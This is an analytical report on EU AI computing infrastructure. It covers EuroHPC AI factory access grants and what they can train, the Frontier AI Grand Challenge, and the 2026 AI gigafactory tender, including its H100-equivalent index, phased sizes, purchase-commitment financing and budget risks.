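By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. An H100, the type of GPU in MareNostrum 5, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and well-run training jobs reach perhaps 40% of that. One H100 hour then yields 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600, or about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 hours yields about 7.2 × 10²².

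The size of the model this grant can train depends on the amount of training text. The long-standard estimate is that 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, so *D* = 20*N*. The formula is then 120*N*² = 7.2 × 10²², which gives about 24 billion parameters. Many developers now train smaller models on much more text, because a small model takes less computing power to run afterwards. With 200 tokens per parameter, the same grant trains a model of about 8 billion parameters.

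| Grant | Equivalent to | Largest model, 20 tokens per parameter | Largest model, 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU hours | 2 GPUs for three months | 8 billion parameters | 2.4 billion |
| 50,000 GPU hours | 23 GPUs for three months | 24 billion | 8 billion |
| 2.4 million GPU hours | 270 GPUs for a year | 170 billion | 54 billion |

These figures assume one perfect run, but real projects spend many of their hours on experiments, crashes and testing. The A100-type GPUs in Leonardo and MeluXina are also about a third as fast, so the largest model they could train is a little over 40% smaller.

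Adapting an existing model takes far less computing time than training a new one. Training an existing model of 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of Latvian legal text would take the Riga company 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 33 GPU hours. A model of 70 billion parameters would need about 290 GPU hours, so even the smallest grant would cover 17 attempts. The free hours are generous for this kind of work, but much tighter for a company that wants to train a large model of its own.

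### How much companies use the machines

Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, according to Axner's slides. A node is one server, with several GPUs or none. The total is a poor measure of AI companies' use because it covers every field, from climate research to drug design, and counts hours awarded, which may be more than the projects used.

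The 2025 access policy limits the industrial access modes to 30% of the EU's share of computing time, and AI for Science to 25%. The countries that co-finance a machine distribute the hours outside the EU's share. If the EU's share of the hours matches its half of the cost, companies can get at most 15% of a machine's time through EuroHPC. On JUPITER that would be equivalent to about 3,600 of the 24,000 accelerators, although Germany can give companies more from its own share.

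No EU-wide figures seem to be public for how many companies the factories have served or how much of the 30% those companies use. Individual factories publish figures that are hard to compare. Mimer's figure of 200 companies includes any that it "supported", which could mean a course or a conversation. humanxai (2026), an Austrian website, credits the Vienna factory with more than 40 organisations, some of them public bodies. In Barcelona, BSC AI Factory (2025) forecast up to 2,000 users by 2027. Figures for how many companies had received GPU hours, and how many hours they had received, would be far more useful.

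Most of the models known to come from these machines are modest in size. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* presents Dragon, a family of language models whose first version has 3.6 billion parameters. The Commission says Dragon matches the quality of leading models, presumably those of similar size, with a third of the computing power. Training a model of that size on 200 tokens per parameter takes about 11,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of a small Fast Lane grant. OVHcloud's model on JUPITER is also modest in size.

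### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

For larger models, the EU runs competitions with computing time as the main prize. The first, the Large AI Grand Challenge, began in November 2023. Its four winners, Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain, beat 90 other companies, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge*. Each received €250,000 and 2 million hours on LUMI or Leonardo. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that Multiverse Computing also won computing time. The winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters.

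The Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026. The single prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, and the winner's model had to be equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A private company had to lead each entry, and applicants needed expertise in all the EU's official languages and a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters (CINECA, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*). The requirement to have already built such large models must have ruled out most European start-ups.

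A rough estimate of the computing time in the prize can be made from EuroHPC's GPU count. In January 2026 it had 30,324 GPUs in operation and another 27,104 on the way, mostly in JUPITER. Taking 2.5% of the total gives about 1,440 GPUs, or 12.6 million GPU hours over a year, five times the 2.4 million in the table of access modes. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they would deliver about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just about enough to train a conventional model of 400 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens, or 19 per parameter, with no computing time left for failed runs.

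EuroHPC encouraged a mixture-of-experts design, which makes the task easier because the model has many specialised parts but uses only a few of them for each token. If a tenth of the parameters are active at a time, the same computing budget covers ten times as much text. Even so, the prize amounts to less than 2% of the processors planned for a single gigafactory.

The result was due in May and came on 19 June. The winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The announcement does not name the other entrants, so readers cannot judge how strong the field was. Domyn has the required experience. Its earlier models include ones with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. EUROPA plans to publish its model as open source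 and cover all 24 official EU languages. Since the prize is a year of computing time, a finished model is unlikely before mid-2027.

### Full machines and other obstacles

EuroHPC's notices are the best evidence of queues. In the 2026 Large Scale call, it closed MareNostrum 5 and the GPU section of LUMI to new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand". At another point it closed Leonardo and MeluXina to AI for Science applicants for the same reason, according to a second entry on Granted. These four were EuroHPC's main machines for AI before JUPITER, so EuroHPC is unlikely to have much idle capacity. It advises applicants to pick a machine that is still open and expects new systems to ease the shortage, but most of the factories' machines are due in 2027 or later.

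Supercomputers are also awkward for some start-ups to use. Users normally submit jobs to a queue, and software starts each job when enough nodes are free. This batch system works well for scientific simulations and long training runs, but it frustrates engineers who want to try a small change every ten minutes, and it can't support a product that has to respond to customers at any hour. A company also loses access when its grant ends. It will probably have to rent commercial servers to run whatever it has trained.

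To address the administrative side of this problem, EuroHPC designed fast access modes for companies "with minimal administrative overhead". For the technical side, its plans for the factories include cloud services on which users can fine-tune and run models. Two EU-funded projects also offer support. MINERVA provides expert help and FF+ provides funding opportunities, according to the programme for EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026). Companies that need more than the factories can provide will have to wait for the gigafactories, where the EU plans to buy computing time.

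The think tank interface sees a deeper problem in who runs the factories. It found that research institutions dominated the partnerships behind the first 13, and that only two had no academic or research partner. Interface argues that this suits public research but could leave the factories out of touch with the start-ups they are supposed to attract. The criticism is plausible, but it is about how the factories are organised and doesn't show how well they serve companies. In a small example of the same tendency, EuroHPC's November 2026 webinar covered access for companies as well as academics, but both of its success stories came from scientific fields, life sciences and atmospheric physics.

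Barcelona's AI factory has done more than most to attract companies. *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its accelerator programme, which offers start-ups computing time, mentoring and training, left its pilot stage in October 2026. Start-ups can now reach some of the factory's services through the portal of Inception, Nvidia's programme for young AI companies.

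## What an AI gigafactory must be

The European Commission proposed gigafactories to train AI models too large for the AI factories. Between the 2025 plan and the July 2026 tender, the maximum number of sites rose from five to seven, but the minimum size of each fell sharply. The fall is easy to miss because the Commission counted chips of the latest kind, while EuroHPC now counts H100-equivalents. All seven sites together could meet their final minimum with about 83,000 of the newest Nvidia chips on EuroHPC's list, fewer chips than the Commission originally wanted at a single site.

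### The 2025 plan and the 76 expressions of interest

In June 2025 the Commission wanted each gigafactory to have about 100,000 state-of-the-art AI chips, RTÉ reported. It planned to build four or five for €20 billion, according to Euronews (2025). It invited non-binding proposals from companies and investors that might build them.

The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The respondents were data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers, technology companies and investors, some of them from outside Europe. The Commission kept their names confidential. Together they expected to buy at least three million latest-generation GPUs. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they were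 ready to invest more than €230 billion, but Euronews also quoted her warning that not all the projects would materialise.

Three million GPUs works out to an average of about 39,000 per proposal, or 50,000 per site. The true averages may be higher, since three million was a lower bound. Even so, many respondents probably had far fewer than 100,000 chips in mind from the start.

### A legal definition without a number

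The EU had to change EuroHPC's founding regulation before EuroHPC could support gigafactories. While the member states' governments were negotiating the change in the Council of the European Union in late 2025, a Council document still gave a gigafactory's size as "beyond 100,000 advanced AI chips". UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories* reports that the number of sites was still "up to five" when the Council adopted its position.

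The final law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), contains neither figure. It defines a gigafactory as a large, state-of-the-art facility that can handle the full lifecycle of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference. It must also have storage, fast networks, secure cloud access, expert support, and sustainable energy and water supplies. A gigafactory has to be in an EU member state, so the United Kingdom and Switzerland can't host one even though they belong to EuroHPC. An existing AI factory may become a gigafactory.

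The only indication of size is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but isn't binding by itself. It says the next generation of leading models will probably need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The binding articles refer to "the scale of an AI gigafactory" without defining it. Leaving out a fixed number was reasonable because chips improve quickly, but it gave EuroHPC a lot of freedom in writing the tender.

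### Two lots and two phases

EuroHPC JU presented its figures for gigafactories to industry on 16 June 2026, in the slides for *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), and kept them in the tender it opened on 30 July. The tender has one lot for medium-scale sites and one for large-scale sites, and every site grows in two phases. The table gives the minimums from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The phase 2 figures include the chips from phase 1.

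| | Lot 1, medium-scale | Lot 2, large-scale | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase 1, H100-equivalents per site | 25,000 | 40,000 | |
| Phase 1, total | 100,000 | 120,000 | 220,000 |
| Phase 2, H100-equivalents per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | |
| Phase 2, total | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Phase 1, power per site (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW | 120–270 MW |
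| Phase 2, power per site | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

EuroHPC measures gigafactories against JUPITER, which it puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The phase 2 minimums are a little over three and four times that, in line with the recital, but a medium-scale site in phase 1 only has to match JUPITER. Finland's LUMI-AI, an AI factory, could have about twice JUPITER's capacity, so for a while it may be larger than a medium-scale gigafactory that has met its phase 1 minimum.

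The winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to install the first chips and pass a technical audit. They then provide computing time for five years. Phase 2 begins when money from the next EU long-term budget becomes available, and the winners then have up to 12 months to expand. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but it has since extended the bidding for Lot 1 to February. A consortium that signs in spring 2027 would have to start operating by autumn 2028 and would probably reach full size in 2029 or later.

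The second phase is much less certain than the first. Bidders have to submit a "binding roadmap" to full size, but the public money for the second phase is only an estimate. In earlier answers to questions about the tender, EuroHPC JU ruled out a "no-go" decision between funded phases and said a consortium that failed to finish would probably face penalties. These rules address the risk that a consortium backs out, but not the risk that the EU fails to find the money.

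EuroHPC asks for 120 megawatts of power, which is surprisingly high for 75,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts in its ranking test, and at the same efficiency that many would need about 50 megawatts. The French bidding group AION has published a similar ratio. According to Lockwood, AION eventually aims to run the equivalent of 288,000 H100s on 200 megawatts, or 52 megawatts for 75,000. Either EuroHPC expects sites to go well beyond the minimum number of chips, or it based the power figure on older, less efficient hardware. Bidders may propose less power if they can justify it.

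There is no upper limit on size, and larger sites score better. In phase 2, the points for size rise until a site reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents in Lot 1 or 200,000 in Lot 2. If all seven winners reached those sizes, they would have a million H100-equivalents in total. The incentive is fairly weak, though, because a bidder that goes from the minimum size to the size that earns full points in both phases gains only 10 points out of 100 in the final score.

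### What a site of this size could train

At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s do about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is enough to train a conventional model of about 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter. A medium-scale site in phase 1 could train one of about 800 billion parameters.

These models would be large, but far smaller than those the European Commission described in 2025, when it said gigafactories would handle models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Training a conventional model with just 100 trillion would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, or about 950 years on 100,000 H100s. A mixture-of-experts model of that size that used only 1% of its parameters for each token would still take more than nine years.

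### Gigafactories in more than one place

A gigafactory can consist of several sites, provided one consortium runs them as a single system over very fast connections. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. A Lot 2 project in a single country can put 75,000 in one place and the remaining 25,000 elsewhere in that country. A project across several countries may have one site in each. EuroHPC JU gives the example of 75,000 in one member state and 50,000 in another, which together are enough for Lot 2.

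The smaller sites have to support the main one, for example by providing backup, taking over some of its work or offering specialised processors. EuroHPC calls them "AIGF Antennas" in its June slides, a name easily confused with "AI factory antennas".

For training, 125,000 chips in one building are better than 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another. Results take about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, compared with microseconds inside a data centre. Developers can train across distant sites by exchanging results less often, but this is harder to do well. Inference is much easier to divide, because each site can answer different users.

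The scoring rules don't fit the example very well either. When EuroHPC awards points for size, it counts only sites that reach gigafactory scale on their own. If that rule is read literally, the project with sites of 75,000 and 50,000 would qualify for Lot 2 but count as only 75,000, and the phase 2 points in that lot start at 100,000.

### Three layers of service

EuroHPC wants more than access to chips. The tender describes three layers of service:

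| Layer | What users get | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Direct access to processors and storage, with software to manage large jobs | Experts with their own software |
| 2. Development platform | Ready-made programming environments, tools for tracking experiments, automatic scaling for finished models | Scientists and AI developers |
| 3. Ready-to-use AI | Hosted models, translation and document tools, safety filters, checks for compliance with the AI Act | Public administrations and smaller companies |

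Under the first contract, the public buyers will give layer 3 half of their computing time at medium-scale sites and 40% at large-scale sites, with the rest going to the other two layers. The contracting authorities can shift this split by up to 10% at the start and change it more freely later.

On the upper layers, start-ups would not have to wait in batch queues as they do at the AI factories. A company could fine-tune a model on layer 2 and keep it available to its customers. Under the regulation, small and growing companies will be able to use the EU's share of the computing time free of charge for their own innovation work.

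The mix fits less well with the original aim of training leading European models. Layer 3 consists largely of inference, so up to half of the time that public money buys will go to running existing models. If the public buyers want to use their whole share at once for a very large training run, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". A gigafactory's commercial customers may use their time differently.

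### How EuroHPC converts chips

Bidders can use different chips, so EuroHPC multiplies the number of each type by an index score, with the H100 at 1.00. Annex 6 of the tender explains how to calculate the score. For each level of numerical precision, the formula combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its memory:

*P* = 1 / (1 / (*I* × *BW* / *f*) + 1 / *C*)

*C* is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and *BW* is the amount of data it can read from memory per second. *I* is the number of operations per byte of data, which EuroHPC fixes at 0.25 for 16-bit numbers and 0.5 for 8-bit numbers. The factor *f* is 0.001, and the formula divides by it, which multiplies the memory speed by 1,000. EuroHPC describes *f* as the efficiency of the memory, but it makes more sense as an allowance for the chip using each piece of data many times.

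Nvidia's published figures for the H100 are 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The memory term is therefore 0.25 × 3.35 / 0.001, or 837.5 trillion, and *P* comes to about 453 trillion. The other precisions work the same way, and a weighted sum gives the overall result:

| Precision | Weight | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | *P* | Weighted |
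|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 67 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 989 | 453 | 158.7 |
| 8-bit | 37.5% | 1,979 | 907 | 340.2 |
| 4-bit | 22.5% | Not supported | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **501.8** |

EuroHPC's official baseline is 501.08, almost the same. A bidder divides another chip's total by this baseline to get that chip's index score. The close match suggests that EuroHPC used Nvidia's theoretical peak speeds for the H100, although Annex 6 asks for speeds that a chip can sustain. A supplier that follows the instructions and reports sustained speeds for a chip not yet on the list could therefore put itself at a disadvantage.

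A medium-scale site needs only about 10,300 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips to count as 75,000 H100-equivalents. The chips would fit into 144 racks of 72 each.

| Chip | Index score | Chips for 25,000 | Chips for 40,000 | Chips for 75,000 | Chips for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 7,800 | 12,500 | 23,400 | 31,300 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,500 | 12,000 | 22,500 | 29,900 |
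| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 4.55 | 5,500 | 8,800 | 16,500 | 22,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 3,700 | 5,900 | 11,000 | 14,700 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 7.26 | 3,400 | 5,500 | 10,300 | 13,800 |

The method favours newer chips because it counts 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. Newer chips do it very quickly, while the H100 gets no credit for it. By the same calculation, 4-bit work accounts for nearly one point of the B200's 3.20. In the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers use for most training, a B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. A site with 23,400 B200s would count as 75,000 H100-equivalents but train models about as fast as 53,000 H100s.

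Some scores are also odd. The B300 gets 3.02 as a single chip but 4.55 in the GB300 rack, which contains the same type of GPU. For the B200 and its rack version, the difference is only 7%. EuroHPC admits that any standard measure involves compromises, and bidders have to accept this one without appeal.

### Whether the plan shrank

Digital Today presented the June plan as a retreat, repeating a report by the cryptocurrency outlet Cryptopolitan that the EU had scaled back its tender. Bloomberg's *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* described the €20 billion plan as floundering and said that delays and funding problems had alienated some potential partners. In July, by contrast, Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported that the EU had increased the number of sites to seven after strong interest.

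Telecompaper is right about the number of sites, but the reports of a retreat are more accurate about capacity. The GB200 was a current chip when the Commission made its plan. Five sites with 100,000 GB200s each would have had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's index. The new minimum of 600,000 is about a third of that, and a sixth of what the same five sites would have with as many Vera Rubin chips.

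The Commission could reply that it always compared its 100,000 processors with the 25,000 in the largest AI factory, and that JUPITER's chips belong to the H100 generation. By that measure, the old plan amounted to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the total has risen by a fifth. I find this less convincing because officials so often talked about state-of-the-art chips, and nobody planning a flagship data centre in 2025 to open a few years later would have filled it with H100s.

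Some of the press also misread the change of unit. The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reported that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips and be roughly four times as powerful as the EU's largest existing data centres. Only the three large-scale sites have a minimum of 100,000, and they don't have to reach it until phase 2. The minimum is counted in H100-equivalents, so about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips would meet it. The article's two claims also contradict each other, since 100,000 Vera Rubin chips would have about 30 times JUPITER's capacity.

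E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* came closer, with 25,000 to 75,000 chips at four sites and 40,000 to 100,000 at three, but it didn't say that the unit is H100-equivalents. EuroHPC's own wording is also unclear. The tender asks for "25,000 (H100-equivalent) of the latest state-of-the-art AI advanced chips", and its rules for multi-site projects often say only "AI chips".

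### The case for smaller sites built in stages

The best argument for building in stages is that AI chips lose value quickly. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* reports a warning that much of the budget could go on chips that are behind in price and performance by the time the sites open. A medium-scale site can buy a third of its capacity first and the rest a year or two later, when newer chips are available and it can see how many customers it has.

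Power is another reason to start small. A grid connection for 15 to 30 megawatts is easier to find than one for 120, and according to The Next Web, electricity in Europe costs two to three times as much as in the United States or China. A half-empty site would waste money. EuroHPC JU also noted before the tender that projects of this size are normally built in stages.

Smaller sites make more sense if Europe mostly needs computing power to adapt and run models. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that some legislators and experts doubt whether huge general-purpose sites are the right goal, and that there is interest in more specialised uses. Seven sites in at least seven countries could serve hospitals, manufacturers and public administrations well even if none could train a leading model.

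But the Commission proposed gigafactories to train such models. If the second phase is never funded, Europe will have four more machines roughly the size of JUPITER and three somewhat larger ones. They would be useful but would not meet EuroHPC's definition of a gigafactory.

The 220,000 H100-equivalents of phase 1 would make a powerful training cluster if they were all in one place. With the chips divided among seven consortia, no site needs to have more than 40,000. Dividing them makes it easier to win support from national governments, but it works against the plan's original purpose of concentrating computing power.

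xAI got its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis running in 122 days and has since expanded it to 200,000 GPUs. EuroHPC allows 18 months for a much smaller first phase. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so by the time the gigafactories reach full size, their minimum will be measured against a chip about seven years old. Building in phases would be easier to defend if EuroHPC raised the phase 2 minimum as chips improved. Under the current tender, a consortium can meet the same target with fewer chips by waiting for better ones.

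## How gigafactories are paid for and who is bidding

Private investors are supposed to build the gigafactories, and the EU and national governments will then buy some of the computing time. The EU has €1 billion for this in its current budget and may add as much as €4 billion from the next one. It expects private investors to put in at least twice as much as all the public buyers combined. By 5 December 2026, bidding had closed for the three large-scale sites but was still open for the four medium-scale ones.

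### From contract to first payment

A developer that borrows money for a data centre has to convince the lender that it will have customers. A purchase commitment helps because one large customer signs before construction starts. Wind farm developers often finance their projects this way, with a contract to sell the electricity before the wind farm is built. EuroHPC JU's tender uses the energy industry's term for this, "off-take model".

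For a medium-scale site, the process would run as follows:

1. The winning consortium signs two contracts with EuroHPC, which acts for the EU and the participating states. A framework contract of up to six and a half years sets the general terms, and a first specific contract sets the services and the budget.
2. The consortium raises the money, prepares the building and power supply, and installs the first chips. It has up to 18 months.
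3. The site has to pass a technical audit. Until then the consortium receives no public money.
4. The EU and the states pay in instalments for five years, at prices the consortium offered in its bid. The EU pays up to €100 million and the states at least match it, so a site that qualifies for the full amount receives about €40 million a year.
5. If the next EU budget provides the money, EuroHPC signs further contracts and the consortium expands the site.

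These payments would probably buy a fairly small part of the site's computing time. A gigafactory with 25,000 H100-equivalents running continuously would supply about 1.1 billion GPU hours in five years. At Granted's estimate of $3 per hour, €200 million would buy about 7% of those hours, and €400 million would buy about 9% of the hours at a large-scale site. The tender includes a request for large volume discounts, and prices may well fall before the sites open. Even at $1 per hour, the public share would be only about 21% of a medium-scale site and 27% of a large one. The consortium has to find other customers for the rest.

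### Why not a construction grant?

EuroHPC chose to support gigafactories by guaranteeing demand rather than contributing directly to the investment. The amended EuroHPC regulation allowed either option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Construction grants and purchase commitments differ mostly in timing and risk. A construction grant arrives while the consortium is still paying builders and chip suppliers, so it reduces the amount the consortium must borrow. If the project fails, the public may have paid for a half-finished building. With a purchase commitment, the consortium finances everything first and bears the loss if the gigafactory never passes the audit.

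Money that arrives later is also worth less. Suppose a consortium pays 8% interest and receives €40 million at the end of each of the five years. The five payments are worth about €160 million on the day the site opens, and about €142 million when the consortium signs the contract 18 months earlier. A €200 million grant at signature would be worth around 40% more.

Lockwood puts the split at 17% from the EU, 17% from the member states and 66% from the consortium, which also has to cover all the running costs. To him it looks like a public subsidy for private enterprise. He has a point about ownership, since EuroHPC owns the new AI factory machines but will only be a customer of the gigafactories. But the public does get computing time for its money. Whether the payments contain a subsidy depends on the price of that time, which nobody outside the consortia and EuroHPC will know before the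 contracts are signed, and perhaps not even then.

### What is in the €30 billion

The official total for seven sites has five parts, and they differ greatly in how certain they are:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million) | Available in the 2021–2027 budget |
| States, phase 1 | At least €1 billion | Promised, but some states were still completing budget procedures in November |
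| EU, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion (4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million) | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| States, phase 2 | At least as much as the EU | Indicative |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Expected |

The Next Web counted about €1 billion of the total as committed when the tender opened. But that money is only earmarked until EuroHPC signs contracts with the winners, which it plans to do in 2027.

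Several states can share the matching payment. At a large-scale site, for example, one could pay €120 million and another €80 million. If the states promise more than the EU does, they have to either cut their contributions to the EU's level or buy the additional time under the EU's state aid rules, which limit government support for companies.

Some of the money that states use to match the EU's contribution may also come from EU funds. While governments were negotiating the regulation, the Council of the European Union explained in a paper how states could invest in gigafactories using what was left of their allocations from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, or from regional funds. The recovery fund's deadline was August 2026, before any consortium had to bid, so regional funds look like the more practical source now.

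Under a purchase commitment, the public money arrives only when the sites are running, so the consortia have to raise the full cost of the first phase from their own capital and loans. The later public payments help them recover that cost. The usual €30 billion total is therefore also a little misleading, because it adds €10 billion of public money to €20 billion of private money as if both were available to build the sites.

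### How the 17% cap works

The sums in the tender are maximums. In each phase, the EU may pay no more than 17% of a project's IT capital cost, even if that is less than the amount listed for its lot.

IT capital cost means roughly the price of the computer and its installation. It includes accelerators, other processors, storage, networks, racks, cooling for the equipment and the software needed to offer AI services. It leaves out the building, site preparation, general utilities, running costs and value added tax. Dividing the EU's maximum payment by 0.17 gives the equipment a consortium has to buy to receive all of it:

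| | EU maximum | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-scale site, phase 1 | €100 million | €588 million |
| Medium-scale site, phase 2 | €400 million | €2.35 billion |
| Medium-scale site, both phases | €500 million | €2.94 billion |
| Large-scale site, phase 1 | €200 million | €1.18 billion |
| Large-scale site, phase 2 | €800 million | €4.71 billion |
| Large-scale site, both phases | €1 billion | €5.88 billion |
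| All seven sites, both phases | €5 billion | €29.4 billion |

The €30 billion probably comes from the last line. If the EU and the states each pay 17% of €29.4 billion, they pay €10 billion together and private investors pay the other €19.4 billion, close to the official €20 billion. The total also fits the tender's estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per gigafactory, or €28 billion to €35 billion for seven.

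A consortium that builds only the minimum required computing capacity would probably get much less than the maximum EU funding. Luxembourg is paying about €79,000 for each GPU in its new AI factory machine. Each counts as roughly 3.4 H100s on EuroHPC's index, so the price is around €23,200 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the seven sites together would need €13.9 billion of equipment to reach their final minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents. The EU could pay at most €2.4 billion of that, less than half of the €5 billion in the tender.

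| At Luxembourg's price | Equipment for the final minimum | Most the EU could pay | Ceiling in the tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-scale site | €1.74 billion | €296 million | €500 million |
| Large-scale site | €2.32 billion | €394 million | €1 billion |

This estimate is rough because Luxembourg's price includes maintenance and is for a small order, and because chip prices in 2028 are unknown. But computing performance per euro tends to rise, which would reduce the EU's payment further.

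At Luxembourg's price, a medium-scale site would need about 127,000 H100-equivalents to reach the full EU amount, and a large-scale site about 254,000. Both are somewhat above the sizes that earn bidders full marks for scale. EuroHPC seems to have set the funding ceilings for sites much larger than its minimum requires.

Because the cap depends on IT capital cost, a consortium that negotiates a lower price for the same chips also reduces the most the EU can pay it. But bids score higher if they offer low prices for computing time, so a consortium that negotiates well still has an advantage in winning the contract.

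### Who loses if demand or the budget falls short

The consortium bears most of the commercial risk. The public buyers agree to buy a fixed amount of computing capacity, and if companies don't buy the rest, the consortium still has to repay its loans and pay for electricity and staff. It also has to earn its money back before the chips lose most of their value.

It is unclear whether gigafactories will attract enough paying customers. In the subtitle of *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a report for the think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether the sites will be sanctuaries of innovation or "cathedrals in the desert", impressive buildings with little economic activity around them. The machines at the AI factories are full, but smaller firms use them for free, so this is weak evidence of what companies would pay at a gigafactory. Under the tender, consortia can therefore begin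 with a few very large customers, including American cloud companies, but are asked to add a wider range of customers later.

Taxpayers bear the risk that computing prices will fall, because bidders quote a price for each type of chip for the whole length of the contract. If the market price of computing time halves by 2030, the EU and the states will be paying too much for the time they ordered in phase 1. They are better protected in phase 2, when the price per unit of computing performance cannot exceed the level in the original bid.

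The next EU budget is a risk for both sides. The contract legally binds the EU only for phase 1. According to EuroHPC JU, the later €4 billion depends first on the 2028–2034 budget, its funding programmes and a successor to EuroHPC, and then on a financing decision, a work programme and annual appropriations. A consortium may therefore have reserved land and 120 megawatts of power for an expansion that the EU cannot help fund. It could expand anyway with private customers, or stay at a third of the planned size. If it did not expand, the public would still receive the computing time it had ordered, but from a much smaller facility than the Commission promised.

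The most likely source of the €4 billion is the European Competitiveness Fund, which would combine much of the EU's spending on industry and technology. The Commission proposed the fund in July 2025 with a budget of about €409 billion, including the Horizon Europe research programme. The gigafactories would need about 1% of that, so a moderate cut to the fund wouldn't necessarily rule them out. But they would compete for money with defence, space, clean energy and biotechnology.

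The budget talks were still open when EuroHPC published the tender in July 2026, and all sums in it from 2028 onwards are marked "indicative". Every member state must agree to a long-term budget, and the European Parliament must consent. Governments tend to settle late, and they adopted the current budget on 17 December 2020, two weeks before it took effect. If they adopt the next one as late, the winning consortia will have signed their contracts and started building before they know whether there will be a second phase.

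### The European Investment Bank

The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member states own, has helped prepare projects for private lenders. The Commission and the EIB Group signed a memorandum of understanding on 4 December 2025. Under it, the group offers tailored advice to consortia that responded to the Commission's call for expressions of interest, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC and EIB sign Memorandum of Understanding to support AI Gigafactories* (2025). Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) described the aim as making major projects worth investing in.

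This advice is useful because the public payments alone won't satisfy a lender. A medium-scale consortium that borrowed half of the €588 million for its first equipment, at 8% over five years, would have to repay about €74 million a year. Public payments of €40 million would cover a little over half of that, leaving nothing for electricity, staff or the building. The lender would also want to see contracts with other customers.

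The EIB could lend to a gigafactory later, but the memorandum is not itself a loan, and the bank would have to assess each project on its merits. Any loan would count towards the money the consortium has to raise, so it would not add to the €10 billion of public purchases.

### Three deadlines

Table.Media reported in December 2025 that the tender, already running late, would start in early 2026. It opened on 30 July, and bidders had 15 weeks, until 12 November, to put together projects worth billions of euros.

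In October EuroHPC moved the deadline for both lots to 3 December. On 5 November it kept that date for the large-scale sites but gave bidders for the medium-scale sites until 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Thirteen states had signed up to host or help pay for medium-scale sites, compared with five for large ones, which may be why the medium-scale lot needed more time.

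The delay raises some doubt about the half of the phase 1 money that states are meant to provide. When the tender opened, it described the national contributions as firm and backed by commitment letters. Three months later, some governments evidently still had to approve theirs. The February deadline leaves just under eleven months to evaluate the bids and sign contracts before the current EU budget period ends. That should be enough, but there isn't much room for another long extension.

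The November decision meant that bidders who had started early had to enter their tenders again through new links, because EuroHPC cancelled all draft and submitted tenders in its system for both lots.

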